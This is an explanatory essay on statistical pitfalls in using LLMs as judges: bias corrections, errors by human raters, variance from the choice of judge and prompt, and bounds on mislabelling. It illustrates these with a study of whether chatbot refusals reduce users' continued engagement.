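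Those errors are large compared with the effects that many experiments try to measure. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per audit. In the chatbot example, a correction learned on the old version would underestimate the new version's pass rate by about 2.2 points, and an audit with 200 labels would detect this error less than one time in five. The new version would probably pass the audit, and the company would conclude it was no better than the old one.

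Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting the first model's stored answers to resemble those another model would write. This method ranked only 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, worse than chance, because the first model rarely writes answers typical of the others.

On 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, the learned correction was much more precise than Rogan–Gladen, with intervals of ±1.5 points compared with about ±13.6. Part of this advantage comes from using the judge's full score, whereas Rogan–Gladen uses only a pass or fail. Rogan–Gladen did better when the balance of outcomes in the labelled sample differed from that in the test data. When the labelled sample had a balance of 30% or 70% and the true rate was about 51%, the learned correction was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below one point.

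The main test used GPT-5's scores in place of human labels, so it shows that a cheap model's scores can be adjusted to match an expensive model's, not that the method recovers human judgements. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and may share biases that people don't have, and neither the correction nor the audit could detect those.

### When the human labels are wrong

The tests by Fiedler and by Landesberg and Narayan therefore give little evidence about errors by human raters, because their correct labels came from an answer key or GPT-5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses human votes, but assumes that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule. Real raters make mistakes, which every correction treats as the truth.

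Suppose the raters mislabel a random 5% of the replies in each arm. Their errors shrink the estimated effect from 2.0 points to 1.8, just as a judge's would, and labeling more replies only narrows the interval around 1.8. Taking the majority label from three people per reply would bring the estimate to 1.97, if their errors are independent.

A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the raters share. Suppose they never approve a bad reply, but recognise 97% of the old version's good replies and only 94% of the new version's, because they find its longer replies tiresome. With enough labels, the corrected rates would be 61.1% for both versions, so the improvement would disappear. This could happen even if the raters agreed with each other almost perfectly. Hiding which version wrote each reply would not remove their dislike of long replies.

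To find such a bias, the company needs evidence more reliable than the raters' opinion. For a support ticket, an engineer could follow the instructions in a reply and see whether the problem goes away. Toxicity and politeness depend partly on people's reactions, so a more reliable standard may not exist for them. In that case, researchers can only say whose judgement they are estimating and test whether the effect changes with a different group of raters.

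### The choice of judge and prompt

The usual standard error of an uncorrected judged effect reflects which cases were sampled. It omits how much the marks would vary with another judge or a reworded prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated this missing variation in two applications, one about safety and one about political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the choice of judge and prompt, so intervals that included it would have been roughly two to three times as wide. More data make the understatement worse, because they shrink the sampling error but not the error from the choice of judge and prompt.

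Running the same judge repeatedly misses the variation that comes from changing the model or the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a high randomness setting, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the prompt could change the verdicts substantially, while the randomness setting had a fairly small effect. Messing recommends spreading a fixed number of judge calls over several models and prompts, which cut the estimation error on one benchmark by about half without raising the cost.

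The choice of judge and prompt matters much less when the team has human labels from each arm. But each correction applies to only one combination of judge and prompt, so after changing either, the team must run the new combination on the labelled replies, though it doesn't need new human labels. The team should choose the combination before looking at the corrected effects. If it tries ten and reports the most favourable result, the interval will be too narrow, even though each of the ten corrections is valid by itself.

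### Bounds when labels are scarce

A team without thousands of human labels can still work out how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between arms to reverse the sign of the measured effect. The formula for arm-dependent error has an extra term that weights the gap in sensitivity by the share of good replies in the treated arm and the gap in specificity by the share of bad ones. Because the two shares sum to one, the term is at most g points in either direction if neither gap exceeds g points. A judged effect larger than g points therefore has the right sign, apart from sampling error, as long as the judge is better than guessing.

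The chatbot's −0.25 fails this test unless the judge's accuracy is nearly the same in both arms. A judged effect of 20 points passes unless sensitivity or specificity differs between arms by at least 20 points, which a small labelled sample can rule out. With 50 good and 50 bad replies labelled in each arm and a judge that is about 90% accurate, the margin of error on each difference is about 12 points. If researchers expect the judge to perform within known limits, they can also build those limits into the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by estimating the judge's true- and false-positive rates together with the result.

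Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, worked out such bounds for a study of whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. In this study, the judge labels the treatment, not the outcome. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such conversations in public logs, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request. The outcome was whether the user sent another message, which the logs show directly. But GPT-5.4-mini decided which responses were refusals, with the classifier WildGuard filling gaps, so a labelling error puts a conversation in the wrong group.

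In 7 of the 13 model-log combinations with enough data, refusals significantly reduced the chance that the user continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The largest effect was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Based on the published figures, about 16.5% of its users continued after a refusal, while an estimated 33.9% would have continued if the model had answered.

To see how mislabelling could explain this, suppose a share ε of the supposed refusals were really answers. In the worst case, none of those users continued, so all the users who did continue belong to the true refusals. The rate of continuing after a true refusal is then 16.5% ÷ (1 − ε), which reaches 33.9% when

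ε = 1 − 16.5 ÷ 33.9 = 51%

Even if the labelling errors were the kind that would reduce the effect most, more than half of the labelled refusals would have to be wrong before the effect disappeared. Kireyev made a similar calculation for refusals mislabelled as answers, assuming that every user who received one continued. No humans labelled the conversations, so Kireyev compared these thresholds with how often WildGuard disagreed with the original labels.

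| Model | Effect (points) | Wrong refusal labels needed | Refusal labels WildGuard rejects | Wrong answer labels needed | Answer labels WildGuard rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | 51.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | 24.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | −2.9 | 28.9% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

The GPT-4 result is safe by either measure. For GPT-4o, mislabelling 3.1% of the answers could cancel the effect, and the two judges disagree on 2.4%. The formulas also somewhat overstate how much mislabelling the results can withstand, because they hold the rest of the analysis fixed. When Kireyev changed labels in the data and repeated the whole analysis for two models, the effect vanished for GPT-4o when 24.5% of refusal labels were wrong, compared with 28.9% by the formula. For a version of GPT-4 Turbo, it vanished at 17.6%, compared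 with 31.5% by the formula.

As a further check, Kireyev repeated the study with WildGuard's labels alone. All seven effects stayed negative, but the one for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant. For GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic, where the original effect was close to zero, WildGuard rejected 82% of the refusal labels.

Neither check can reveal errors that the two judges share. For example, both judges may label a response as an answer when it declines the request but offers something related, which the user may see as a refusal. Having people label a few hundred conversations, drawn at random from both arms, would give actual error rates to compare with the thresholds.
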